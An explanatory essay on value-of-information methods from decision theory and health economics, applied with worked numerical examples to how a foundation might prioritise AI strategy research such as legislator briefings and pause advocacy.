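# Value-of-Information Models Applied to AI Strategy Research

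## AI strategy research and the value of information

AI strategy research is the study of which high-level plans and priorities would best make the arrival of advanced AI go well. It competes for money and people with the work it could guide, such as technical safety research or advocacy, so funders have to judge how much of it to support. Value-of-information models, which come from decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty), offer one way to do this. They estimate the value of a piece of research from how likely its findings are to change what somebody does and how much better the new choice would be than the old one.

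In an essay that also gave the reasons for founding the research organisation Convergence, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson place strategy research between values research and tactics research. Values research is about what to aim for, and tactics research is about how to carry out an existing plan. Their example of a tactical question is how to foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. Strategy research would determine whether the plan should include easing the competition over AI at all, and what that should take priority over. They concede that the line between strategy and tactics is gradual.

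Macrostrategy is the broadest strategy research, on which large issues and long-run outcomes matter most. The term is not standard. According to 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, nobody has agreed on a single name for the field, and probably only dozens of people do AI-related work in it full-time. Some of the questions they and their colleagues in AI strategy take on:

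- When would an AI takeoff, a very fast rise in what AI systems can do, happen, and how would it play out?
- How does the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse divide among AI, engineered pandemics and other causes?
- Should people worried about AI concentrate on misalignment (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend), or spread out over neglected problems such as a gradual loss of human influence?

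Both organizations and individuals could act on an answer. A foundation could move its grants from one problem to another. A laboratory could add a topic to its research, as Anthropic did with the welfare of AI systems. 80,000 Hours traces that subject to macrostrategy researchers. Governments and international bodies could change policy, and the UN Secretary-General's office has taken advice on existential risk from the philosopher Toby Ord. An individual researcher could work on something else.

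The usual case for AI strategy research starts from uncertainty. In a passage that Rozendal and colleagues quote, Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". The sign of an intervention is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or harmful (negative). For example, briefing policymakers on AI risk could make governments less willing to take the subject seriously if the briefers approach the wrong policymakers, or approach the right ones clumsily. Rozendal and colleagues infer from this uncertainty that there is valuable information to gain, but the inference also depends on their further claim that different answers to the open questions would call for quite different priorities. Value-of-information models are a way to check that claim case by case.

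### A programme that may help or harm

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible results, each weighted by the credence that it will happen.

Take a foundation that is deciding whether to fund a programme of briefings for legislators. If the programme helps, it is worth +10 in some unit of good done. If it harms, it is worth −12. Leaving it alone is worth 0. The foundation's credence that the programme helps is 0.6, so its credence that the programme harms is 0.4. The expected value of funding is

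0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−12) = 6 − 4.8 = 1.2

which beats 0, so the foundation funds it. Now suppose the foundation could learn the sign first, with certainty and at no cost. With probability 0.6 it would hear that the programme helps, fund it and get 10. With probability 0.4 it would hear that the programme harms, leave it alone and get 0. Before hearing anything, the foundation can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

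The difference, 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the gain from removing all the uncertainty before the decision. It is four times the programme's expected value. The ratio is so high because the good and bad cases nearly cancel, so the programme's expected value is small even though learning which case holds would be worth a lot.

All of the 4.8 comes from the case where the programme harms. Perfect information would let the foundation avoid a loss of 12 that has a probability of 0.4, and 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. If the programme helps, the information makes no difference, because the foundation would have funded it anyway. Had the foundation's initial credence that the programme helps been 0.5, the programme's expected value would have been −1 and the foundation would have rejected it. Perfect information would then have been worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, all of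 it from the case where the programme helps, because the foundation would otherwise have missed that gain.

Research has decision value only if some possible finding would change a choice. Suppose the worse outcome were +1 instead of −12, with the same credences. The foundation would be just as unsure about the outcome, but it would fund the programme either way, so the EVPI would be zero.

In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) contrasted the value of information with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information by probabilities alone. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information on Shannon's measure. Howard argued that a decision-maker could not use any such measure to identify which uncertainty matters, because it leaves out the consequences.

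### The general formula and its origins

With any number of options and any number of ways the world might be, the calculation has the same shape. Write P(s) for the credence in a state of the world s, and V(a, s) for the value of option a in that state. Then

EVPI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ V(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · V(a, s)

The first term assumes the chooser sees the state before picking the best option for it, and averages the results over all states. The second assumes the chooser must pick one option for all states. The foundation's figures for the two terms were 6 and 1.2.

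The method took shape in the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) treated the value of information together with opportunity loss, which is how much worse the chosen option turns out than the best option would have been. The EVPI equals the expected opportunity loss of the best choice available now. The foundation's opportunity loss is 12 with probability 0.4 and zero otherwise, so its EVPI is 4.8. Raiffa later recalled that Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) had persuaded him that classical statistics was the wrong approach to making decisions.

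Howard analyzed a problem in which a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest competing bid. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest competing bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could sell the company certain knowledge of either quantity before it bids. Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by only 1/96, while knowing the lowest competing bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it.

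The range of uncertainty about the competing bid is only twice as wide as the range for the company's own cost, yet the information is worth 27 times as much. Howard's explanation is that a company that knows the competing bid can control whether it wins the contract, by bidding just under it or staying out, while knowing its own cost gives it no such control. For strategy research, this means that the largest uncertainty is not necessarily the one to study first. A foundation might be very unsure when transformative AI will arrive and fairly sure how a certain grantee will behave, and still gain more from checking up on the grantee.

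Knowing both quantities is worth 29/96 to Howard's company, slightly more than the 28/96 sum of their separate values. This is because the company can still lose money if it knows only one of them, but not if it knows both. Valuing research questions one at a time and adding up the results may therefore give the wrong total.

Howard treated the value of clairvoyance as a ceiling on what any real inquiry could be worth, and compared it to the Carnot engine, the idealised engine against which engineers judge actual ones. The company should not pay cost accountants anything close to 1/96 to reduce the uncertainty about its costs. Likewise, the foundation should turn down any study of the programme's sign that costs more than 4.8, and a study that can be wrong is worth less than that.

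Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the idea to global catastrophic risks. He includes AI among these risks, but his worked example covers asteroids, comets and nuclear war, and the possible responses are to deflect the incoming object or stockpile food. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, so Barrett measured options by how much risk they remove per dollar and avoided putting a price on the catastrophe.

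That choice has the odd consequence that research can have positive value in Barrett's formula even when it doesn't change which option is best, provided that the research is cheap and narrows the uncertainty about costs and risks enough. The standard formula gives such research a value of zero. The standard formula seems the better guide for a funder with a fixed decision to make, since learning that a programme is better value than expected does no extra good if the funder was going to pay for it anyway.

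### Good's theorem

Perfect information can't hurt the foundation. It is less obvious whether the same is true of all evidence, including weak and partial evidence. The statistician I. J. Good took up this question in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bet on a horse. One probability that the horse will win is based only on who is riding it, and another is based on the rider and much else. The puzzle is why a bettor should use the second probability if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

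Good answered with a theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it whenever some result with a nonzero chance of occurring would change the choice. Savage had already proved a version in 1954, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched the same idea in a two-page manuscript from the 1920s.

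The proof is short. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results of looking at the evidence, P(eₖ) the credence that result eₖ will turn up, and V(a | eₖ) the expected value of option a given that result. The two policies are then worth:

Choosing now: maxₐ Σₖ P(eₖ) · V(a | eₖ)

Looking first: Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ V(a | eₖ)

Someone who sees the evidence before choosing can pick a different option for each result, or the same option every time. For each result, they do at least as well as someone who commits to one option now, so they also do at least as well on average. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* reduces the proof to a comparison between the maximum of an average and the average of the maxima. The two are equal when one option is best for every possible result, because the evidence then can't change the choice.

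Strategy research hardly ever establishes anything for certain, but the theorem also holds for evidence that only makes a claim more likely. Graves proved this in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* for people who use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule to revise their credences on uncertain evidence.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's result depends on conditions that are easy to miss, some of which Skyrms lists. The chooser must be sure that they will revise their credences correctly after seeing the evidence and then take the best option. Gathering the evidence must also not change the world or the options. Skyrms illustrates this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, uses it up by lighting it to check.

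Four assumptions of value-of-information models matter most for AI strategy research, and real projects can violate all of them: a single decision-maker, precise credences, a known list of options, and evidence that arrives without cost or delay.

The most familiar drawbacks of research are that it takes up the time of scarce researchers and that some programmes lose their value while the funder waits for an answer. Others are harder to see. Rozendal and colleagues point out that the quickest way to learn how policymakers react to talk of existential risk is to talk to them, but that a bad first meeting may be hard to undo. Costello's match example illustrates the same problem. Rozendal and colleagues think desk research is safer because its recommendations are general and leave more time to catch a mistake before anyone acts.

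Researchers disagree about how far hidden costs explain the theorem's apparent failures. Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that every supposed exception hides a cost of learning, and that the theorem holds once that cost is counted. Some of Schwarz's counterexamples fit this view well. In one, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography is better off not learning who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel, which it is natural to call a cost.

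Assuming precise credences is more demanding than it looks. Someone who will say only that the programme's chance of helping is "between 0.4 and 0.7" has no single expected value to maximise, and Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to such imprecise beliefs. Neither formula accounts for options that nobody has thought of yet, though finding new issues and responses is a large part of what 80,000 Hours expect macrostrategy researchers to do.

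The remaining assumption in Good's set-up is a single decision-maker, who both learns and chooses, and whose values are the only ones that count. In AI strategy, a researcher may do the study while a foundation makes the decision. 80,000 Hours warn that macrostrategy researchers will probably be less involved in policy circles than specialists in AI governance, and have less say over the technology than safety staff inside the companies. If the foundation in the example never reads the study, or reads it and funds the programme anyway, its expected value stays at 1.2 no matter how much the researcher has learned.

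Other parties can also respond to the fact that someone is gathering information. In another of Schwarz's cases, a player chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to check for rain. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she predicted that the player would look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. If she predicted that the player wouldn't, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. The player thinks the two predictions equally likely. A player who doesn't look takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. A player who looks becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by the player's earlier credences. The player therefore does better not to look, even though looking is free and the weather doesn't affect the payoffs. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory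 here, on which only the effects of an act count in its favour.) No real predictor is that reliable, but rival governments and AI developers do try to anticipate one another, and a rival who expects a study may act before its results are in.

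## Testing whether a study could change an allocation

The foundation deciding whether to brief legislators can pay for a study of whether the briefings help, perhaps interviews with people who attended earlier ones, but the study may reach the wrong answer. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a study that is informative but can be wrong.

Suppose the study is right 80% of the time. If the programme helps, the finding will be favourable with probability 0.8, and if it harms, the finding will be unfavourable with probability 0.8. The calculation then goes as follows:

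1. Start from the prior, which is the credence held before the study. The foundation's is 0.6 that the programme helps and 0.4 that it harms.
2. Work out how likely each finding is. A favourable one has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for an unfavourable one.
3. Update the credence after each finding. Of the 0.56, a helpful programme accounts for 0.48, so a favourable finding raises the credence that the programme helps to 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857. An unfavourable finding lowers it to 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.273.
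4. Pick the best option after each finding. After a favourable one, funding is worth 0.857 × 10 − 0.143 × 12 ≈ 6.86. After an unfavourable one, funding would be worth −6, so the foundation declines and gets 0.
5. Average over the findings: 0.56 × 6.86 + 0.44 × 0 = 3.84.
6. Subtract the value of choosing now, which is 1.2.

The EVSI is 3.84 − 1.2 = 2.64, a little over half of the 4.8 that perfect information would be worth. The missing 2.16 comes from the study's two kinds of error. The study misses a harmful programme with probability 0.08, which loses 12, for an expected loss of 0.96. It raises a false alarm about a helpful programme with probability 0.12, which loses 10, for an expected loss of 1.2. If the researchers could halve only one of the two error rates, they should halve the false-alarm rate.

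### The decision threshold

The decision threshold is the credence at which the best choice switches from one option to another. If p is the foundation's credence that the programme helps, funding and declining are equally good when 10p = 12(1 − p), which gives p = 12/22, or about 0.545. A finding matters only if it moves the foundation's credence across this threshold. The 80% study could do so, since an unfavourable result would lower the credence from 0.6 to 0.273, well below the threshold.

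A weaker study might shift the foundation's beliefs without changing the allocation. If the study is right only 55% of the time, an unfavourable finding lowers the credence to about 0.551, which is still above the funding threshold. The foundation would fund the programme whatever the study found, so the EVSI is exactly zero. The study has value only if its accuracy exceeds about 55.6%.

A confident prior can also make a study worthless. With a prior of 0.9, an unfavourable finding from the 80% study lowers the credence only to 0.692, which is not enough to change the decision. The study would have to be right more than about 88% of the time to change it.

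Both cutoffs come from one rule, which is easiest to state in odds. A credence of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 (0.6 to 0.4), and the threshold is odds of 1.2 (12 to 10). To change the decision, a finding must be more than 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as likely if the programme harms as if it helps. At a prior of 0.9, the odds are 9, so the finding must be more than 7.5 times as likely. An unfavourable result from the 80% study is 4 times as likely, which is enough to change the decision at a prior of 0.6 but not at 0.9.

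Health economists call the value at which a decision would change a trigger point. *Setting Research Priorities in Global Health* (Woods, Rothery and colleagues, 2018) considers a hypothetical HIV prevention programme in two countries that differ only in what else their health budgets could buy. Averting a DALY (a disability-adjusted life year, roughly a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death) through other spending costs $200 in the poorer country and $500 in the richer one. The best estimate is that the programme multiplies a person's odds of infection by 0.80. For people at low risk, that effect is too small to justify funding the programme in either country. The richer country would fund it if the true figure were below 0.75, which has a probability of 0.34. The poorer country would fund it only if the figure were below 0.54, which has a probability of less than 0.01. Settling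 the question would avert 11,405 DALYs in the richer country and 57 in the poorer one.

The information is worth 200 times as much in one country as in the other, even though the uncertainty is the same in both. Likewise, the same forecast of AI progress could be worth much more to one funder than to another if only the first is close to changing its grants.

### Adoption and cost

So far we have assumed that the foundation acts on whatever it learns. The adoption probability is the chance that a decision-maker acts on a finding that calls for a change, which here means bad news about a programme the foundation was going to fund. If this probability is 30% (an assumed figure, not a measured one), the study's value falls from 2.64 to 0.3 × 2.64 ≈ 0.79. A foundation that readily cites favourable studies may be much less likely to act on unfavourable ones than its staff suppose.

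The last step is to subtract the good that the study's budget would otherwise have done, measured in the same units. If that is 0.5 units, the study has a net value of 0.29 units. If it is 1 unit, the study is worth doing only if the adoption probability is at least 38%.

Improving adoption can be worth more than improving the study. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of methods in health economics, credits Elisabeth Fenwick and colleagues with the first comparison of the two. They defined four cases, with information and its use in practice each either perfect or at its current level, and calculated the value of moving from one case to another. In the foundation's case, a perfect study at 30% adoption is worth 1.44, while the 80% study at 60% adoption is worth 1.58. Researchers with a month to spare might therefore do better to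 spend it agreeing the study's design with the foundation than improving its accuracy.

The calculation also has to use the decision-maker's own prior, because a finding that is new to the researcher may add nothing to what the foundation knows. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a measure for people who make decisions with the help of an AI model. The measure is how much a piece of information could improve on the best use of the information that the person's decisions already reflect. A low score means that the information is irrelevant to the decision or that the person is already using it.

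### Which uncertainty to study

Most strategy questions contain several unknowns, and a project can usually address only one or two. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from removing all uncertainty about one unknown or group of unknowns while the rest stay uncertain. Howard's separate figures for the company's cost and the competing bid are examples.

Suppose the briefings help only if they reach the right legislators (probability 0.75) and the briefers are skilled (probability 0.8). If these are independent, the programme helps with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, as before. If the foundation could learn only whether the audience was right, it would decline to fund the briefings in the 25% of cases where the audience was wrong, avoiding a certain loss of 12. This information is worth 0.25 × 12 = 3. Learning only whether the briefers are skilled is worth 0.2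 × 12 = 2.4. Other things being equal, the foundation should look into the audience first.

These values add up to 5.4, more than the 4.8 for knowing everything, because in 5% of cases both conditions fail and either piece of information alone would have been enough. In Howard's example, the separate values added up to less than the joint value. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends valuing together any unknowns that a single study would inform.

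An unknown that couldn't change the choice, such as whether a successful programme is worth 9 or 11, has an EVPPI of zero.

For larger models, analysts estimate the EVPPI by simulation. They draw a value for the unknown of interest, hold it fixed, draw the other unknowns many times, and record the average result of the best option. They repeat this for many values of the first unknown, average the recorded results, and subtract the value of choosing now. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* compared tests for acute kidney injury with standard care and put the value of perfect information at about £66 million over ten years. Learning the baseline probabilities exactly would be worth £19.29 million, learning the costs would be worth £8.98 million, and learning patients' quality-of-life scores would be worth £0.

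Ranking research questions by their probability of changing the decision can be misleading. In *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) compared two possible studies of an HIV self-testing programme in Malawi, one on its costs and one on how many people it would diagnose. Each had a 33% chance of changing the decision about the programme. But resolving the uncertainty about costs would avert about 89,000 DALYs, compared with about 42,000 for the uncertainty about diagnoses, because mistakes about the costs would do more damage.

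### A formula for two options

Often the possible results aren't as clear-cut as "helps" and "harms". Suppose the foundation has to choose between grants A and B, and its uncertainty about the difference in their value follows a bell curve (a normal distribution). The expected difference is μ, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is σ. Then

EVPI = σ · [φ(z) − z · Φ(−z)], where z = |μ| / σ

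φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the probability that the grant that looks worse is actually better. The part in square brackets is the unit normal loss integral. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace it to Raiffa and Schlaifer and extend the formula to three options.

If A is ahead by 2 units on average and σ is 4, then z = 0.5. The bracket is 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309 ≈ 0.198, and the EVPI is 4 × 0.198 ≈ 0.79. The EVPI falls quickly as σ shrinks, to about 0.17 when σ is 2. When σ is 1, it is less than 0.01, although B still has about a 2% chance of being the better grant.

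The same formula gives the EVSI if σ is replaced by the smaller standard deviation of the estimate that the foundation will hold after the study. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in *Value of Information Analytical Methods* that an exact solution of this kind exists when the study is expected to reduce the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a known amount. In the first case, for a study that reduces the variance from 16 to 12, the new figure is √(16 − 12) = 2. The study is worth about 0.17, roughly a fifth of the value of perfect information.

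The formula assumes a bell curve, and this affects the answer. The briefing programme has an expected value of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 10.8. Putting those into the formula gives an EVPI of about 3.7 instead of the correct 4.8, because a bell curve makes small differences likely, and a wrong choice loses little value when the difference is small. The formula also assumes the foundation must pick one grant, so it doesn't apply to a budget that can be split.

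### A checklist to complete before starting

A researcher can catch many studies that couldn't matter without doing any of this arithmetic. It's enough to write down five things before the project starts. For the briefing study they might be:

1. The decision: whether to fund next year's briefings or leave them alone.
2. The decider: the programme officer who will recommend the grant, by name.
3. The threshold: a credence of about 0.545 that the briefings help.
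4. The finding that would cross it: most of the legislative staff interviewed report that an earlier briefing made their employer less willing to discuss AI risk.
5. The deadline: the date by which the officer has to send the recommendation to the board.

The fourth item is the hardest to fill in and probably the most useful. The researcher has to argue that this finding would be much more likely if the briefings harm than if they help. Staff might complain about any briefing, even one that worked, in which case the finding would hardly change the credence. Showing the fourth item to the programme officer in advance is also a quick way to estimate the adoption probability. If the officer says the foundation would fund the briefings anyway, the study has no decision value for that grant.

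"How fast would an AI takeoff be?" fails at the first item as it stands. It passes once somebody can name a grant that they would make if they thought a takeoff would last months and not if they thought it would last decades, and can say roughly where between the two they would switch. (Research that looks for new options may fail the list for a different reason, because the decision it would inform doesn't exist yet.)

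The time a study takes can change whether it is worth running. In the Malawi case, the study of diagnoses would have taken three years, and Woods, Schmitt and colleagues found that delaying the programme until the results were available would do more harm than never running the study.

Woods, Rothery and colleagues had drawn up a longer list of questions for funders of global health research. Their first question is also how the evidence could influence a decision. They then ask how much of the uncertainty the proposed study would resolve, and whether a price change, a new technology or research already under way might make the answer obsolete. That last question applies well to AI, where a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

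### The precedent in health care

Health technology assessment has the most developed practice to learn from. Its analysts evaluate drugs, devices and other treatments for the bodies that decide whether to pay for them. An early landmark was Claxton (1999), *The irrelevance of inference*. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, the University of York's account of its own researchers' influence, describes how this work rejected traditional statistical tests as a basis for approving treatments. It separated the question of which treatment to use now from the question of whether more evidence would be worth its cost, which those tests combine. The treatment to use now is the one with the highest expected value, however uncertain that value is.

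In 2020, a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, published two reports on value-of-information analysis, one by Fenwick and colleagues and one by Rothery and colleagues. Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the method with three treatments and five equally likely scenarios. Treatment Y has the highest average benefit, 13 units of health, so it is the right choice today, even though X or Z is better in three of the five scenarios. Someone who knew which scenario was true could average 15 units, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 2 units per patient. With 100 patients a year for five years, and future benefits discounted, that comes to 943 units. If a unit is worth $50,000, research on the choice can be worth at most about $47 million.

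They recommend working through the measures in order and stopping early where possible. If the EVPI for all the patients who could benefit is less than the cost of research, the analyst stops. Otherwise, the analyst calculates the EVPPI to find which unknowns are worth studying, and then the EVSI of particular designs. The best design has the largest EVSI after subtracting its costs. If no design has an EVSI greater than its costs, the existing evidence is good enough to decide on.

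The analogy with AI strategy is weakest when the value per patient is multiplied by the number of patients. In the kidney study, perfect information was worth only £11.62 per patient, but the total reached £66 million because so many patients would face the same choice. A foundation may face a given choice about AI once or twice, so the value of its research depends on the size of a few decisions, and errors in the estimate can't average out over many similar cases.

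Woods, Schmitt and colleagues found that research funders don't routinely use value-of-information evidence, although the method is well established in health guidance and journals. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, recommended it in its 2008 and 2013 methods guides, according to York. But Fenwick and colleagues report that its use in real decisions "remains limited", partly because people see it as complex, slow and hard to interpret. Even published analyses often leave out the later steps. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review, found no study that reported an EVSI. AI strategy has less data and fewer trained analysts, so it makes sense to start with the checklist and keep the full calculation for expensive projects.

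### Are the inputs invented?

The obvious objection is that the foundation's numbers (the +10, the −12, the credence of 0.6, the 80% accuracy and the 30% adoption) are all guesses rather than measurements, so any value calculated from them is also a guess. Health economists usually have at least some trials or surveys to start from. Someone who wants a study funded can also choose a prior close to the threshold, where information is worth the most.

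Part of the reply is that people still guess when they leave the numbers out. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, observe that funders mostly set research priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties. They argue that this tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. A written prior can at least be challenged, but that only shows that setting priorities by consensus is also bad.

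Some conclusions hold for every plausible input. When evidence is missing, Woods and colleagues suggest using their spreadsheet to find the assumptions under which a study would be worthwhile, then asking whether anyone believes them. In their own analysis of self-testing, they had assumed that $500 of spending elsewhere would avert one DALY. When they instead used $138, an estimate for general health care in Malawi, neither study had any value, because self-testing would not be worth funding even on optimistic assumptions about its costs and results.

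The foundation can do the same for the briefings with very little information. Suppose everyone involved has a credence of at least 0.8 that the briefings help, and nobody thinks the proposed survey would be right more than 60% of the time. After an unfavourable result, the odds that the briefings help would still be at least 4 × 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.7. The result could then change the decision only if the possible harm were more than 2.7 times the possible gain. If nobody believes the harm would be even twice the gain, the foundation can drop the survey without putting a figure on either.

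This matters more for AI than for health care, because comparing a study's value with its cost rules out few studies when the stakes are enormous. If a decision might affect the chance of human extinction, almost any study with a positive EVSI will appear worth its budget. The threshold test can still rule studies out because it depends only on the ratio of harm to gain.

Like the formulas, the screening reply leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. Rothery and colleagues point out that ignoring uncertainty about a model's structure amounts to assuming the model is perfect.

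Screening also does little to rank the studies that survive it. Two people with credences of 0.6 and 0.8 that the briefings help would both fund them, and might find each other's views reasonable. The 80% study is worth 2.64 to the first person but only 0.32 to the second. At 30% adoption, the second value falls to about 0.1, which probably wouldn't cover the cost of the interviews.

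## Learning an intervention's sign before scaling it

So far the foundation has been choosing whether to fund a programme of briefings at one size, but funders often start small and decide later whether to make a programme ten times bigger. Bostrom's remark in *Superintelligence* that people are unsure even of the sign of many key parameters matters most for that later decision. If the foundation were unsure only how much good the briefings do, it would expand them anyway. But if they might be worth +10 or −12, a tenfold expansion might be worth +100 or −120. The EVPI then rises from 4.8 to 48, while a study of the sign costs about the same as before.

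This is a good reason to learn an intervention's sign before expanding it. But learning takes time, and sometimes a funder can learn the sign only by going ahead.

### Disputed signs in AI safety

Some safety work makes AI models more useful as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which makes it better behaved and easier to sell. Critics have argued that RLHF sped up investment in AI and so left less time for other safety work. Christiano (2023), who helped develop the method, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the speed-up was small, because companies had other ways of making models usable. He also argued that researchers had to get simple methods working before they could study harder problems.

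*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises a different worry, that developers may respond to better safety techniques by taking risks they would otherwise have refused. Suppose a developer will launch a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. A technique that cuts the chance from 16% to 8% gets the system launched, so the public's risk rises from zero to 8%. If the developer would have launched at 16% anyway, the same technique halves the risk. The sign of the technique's effect depends on whether the developer would have launched without it, which a researcher could at least try to find out.

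People also disagree about whether advocating a pause in AI development is net positive or negative. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wants the US and China to slow down together. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. In the group's plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment and keeping the transition reversible (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

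Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the harm delay would do to people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years with one of 1,400 years if superintelligence cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. On these figures, an immediate launch would lengthen the average life unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. If safety work reduces the risk over time, he finds that some delay is often worthwhile, though usually less than ten years. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, argues in *Full speed ahead* that the case for acceleration is abhorrent in present circumstances.

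Research could settle only part of this dispute. Bostrom deliberately leaves out the interests of future generations, and someone who gives them great weight could accept all his facts and still want a much longer delay. Both sides also need to know how fast safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, the longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but not negligible, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting is nearly pointless if it is very slow. A finding about the rate of progress could therefore lengthen or shorten the recommended delay.

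The sign of some other interventions depends on several forecasts at once. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, lists conditions under which promoting brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain as software) would help. The case is stronger for someone who doubts that humans will learn to control AI by themselves, and weaker for someone who expects the research to produce brain-inspired AI first or fears a second dangerous transition from emulations to AI. A funder would want to study whichever of these forecasts could reverse the conclusion.

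### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value waiting for information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner choosing whether to preserve land or develop it. Development is permanent, but the planner can still develop preserved land later. If the planner expects to learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. This value exists even if the planner is risk-neutral. Henry (1974) similarly showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who replace uncertain payoffs with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

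Dixit and Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 in today's money. A firm that builds now because $600 is positive gives up $173.

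The firm has a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to act later, once it knows more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, draws on earlier work to say that a staged decision is a real option only if it has three features: a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a real choice when the time comes. A foundation that has publicly promised to expand the briefings next year has no real option, even if it spends the year collecting evidence.

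Now suppose that perfect news about the sign of the briefings will arrive in a year, whatever the foundation does. Perhaps a funder in another country is about to publish the results of a similar programme. By then a relevant bill may have passed, so delay destroys some share *d* of the benefit. Waiting is then worth

(1 − d) × 0.6 × 10 = 6 × (1 − d)

because the foundation funds the briefings only if the news is good. If the foundation cannot undo the programme, starting now is worth 1.2, as before. Waiting wins unless delay destroys more than 80% of the benefit.

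The answer is very different if the foundation can stop when bad news arrives. Suppose that stopping after a year limits the harm to 3 instead of 12. Starting now is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8

and waiting wins only if delay destroys less than 20% of the benefit. A funder who expects to lose half the benefit by waiting should therefore wait in the first case and start in the second, with the same credence that the briefings help.

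Each cutoff is the expected harm that the foundation could no longer avoid divided by the expected benefit, which gives 4.8 / 6 in the first case and 1.2 / 6 in the second. This suggests that the foundation could make the programme easier to stop instead of waiting. Being able to stop raises the value of starting now from 1.2 to 4.8, so arranging one-year contracts and avoiding public commitments would be worth up to 3.6 to the foundation.

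Waiting is less attractive when the study can be wrong. The study from the previous section is right 80% of the time, so waiting for it is worth 3.84 before any loss from delay, which is 4.8 of expected benefit minus 0.96 of expected harm from harmful programmes it misses. Delay shrinks only the benefit. If the foundation can't undo the programme, it should wait only when delay destroys less than 55% of the benefit.

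The quasi-option value is the value of waiting and receiving news minus the value of waiting without it. If delay removes 10% of the benefit and, for simplicity, 10% of the harm, waiting is worth 5.4 with news and 1.08 without it, so the quasi-option value is 4.32. The total advantage of waiting over an irreversible start is slightly smaller, at 4.2, because the foundation loses 0.12 by postponing a programme that already had a positive expected value.

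Arrow and Fisher's land stays available while the planner waits. Many chances to influence AI don't. If legislators will hold only one vote, the value of *d* may be close to 1, and doing nothing is then as irreversible as acting. (Waiting until AI can do the study more cheaply is another reason for delay, with its own costs.)

### When only acting produces the news

If no other funder is running such briefings, the foundation may learn nothing by waiting a year. Its credence that the briefings help would still be 0.6, and it would have lost some of the benefit. In this case, the option value comes from running a pilot small enough that the foundation could tolerate it going wrong.

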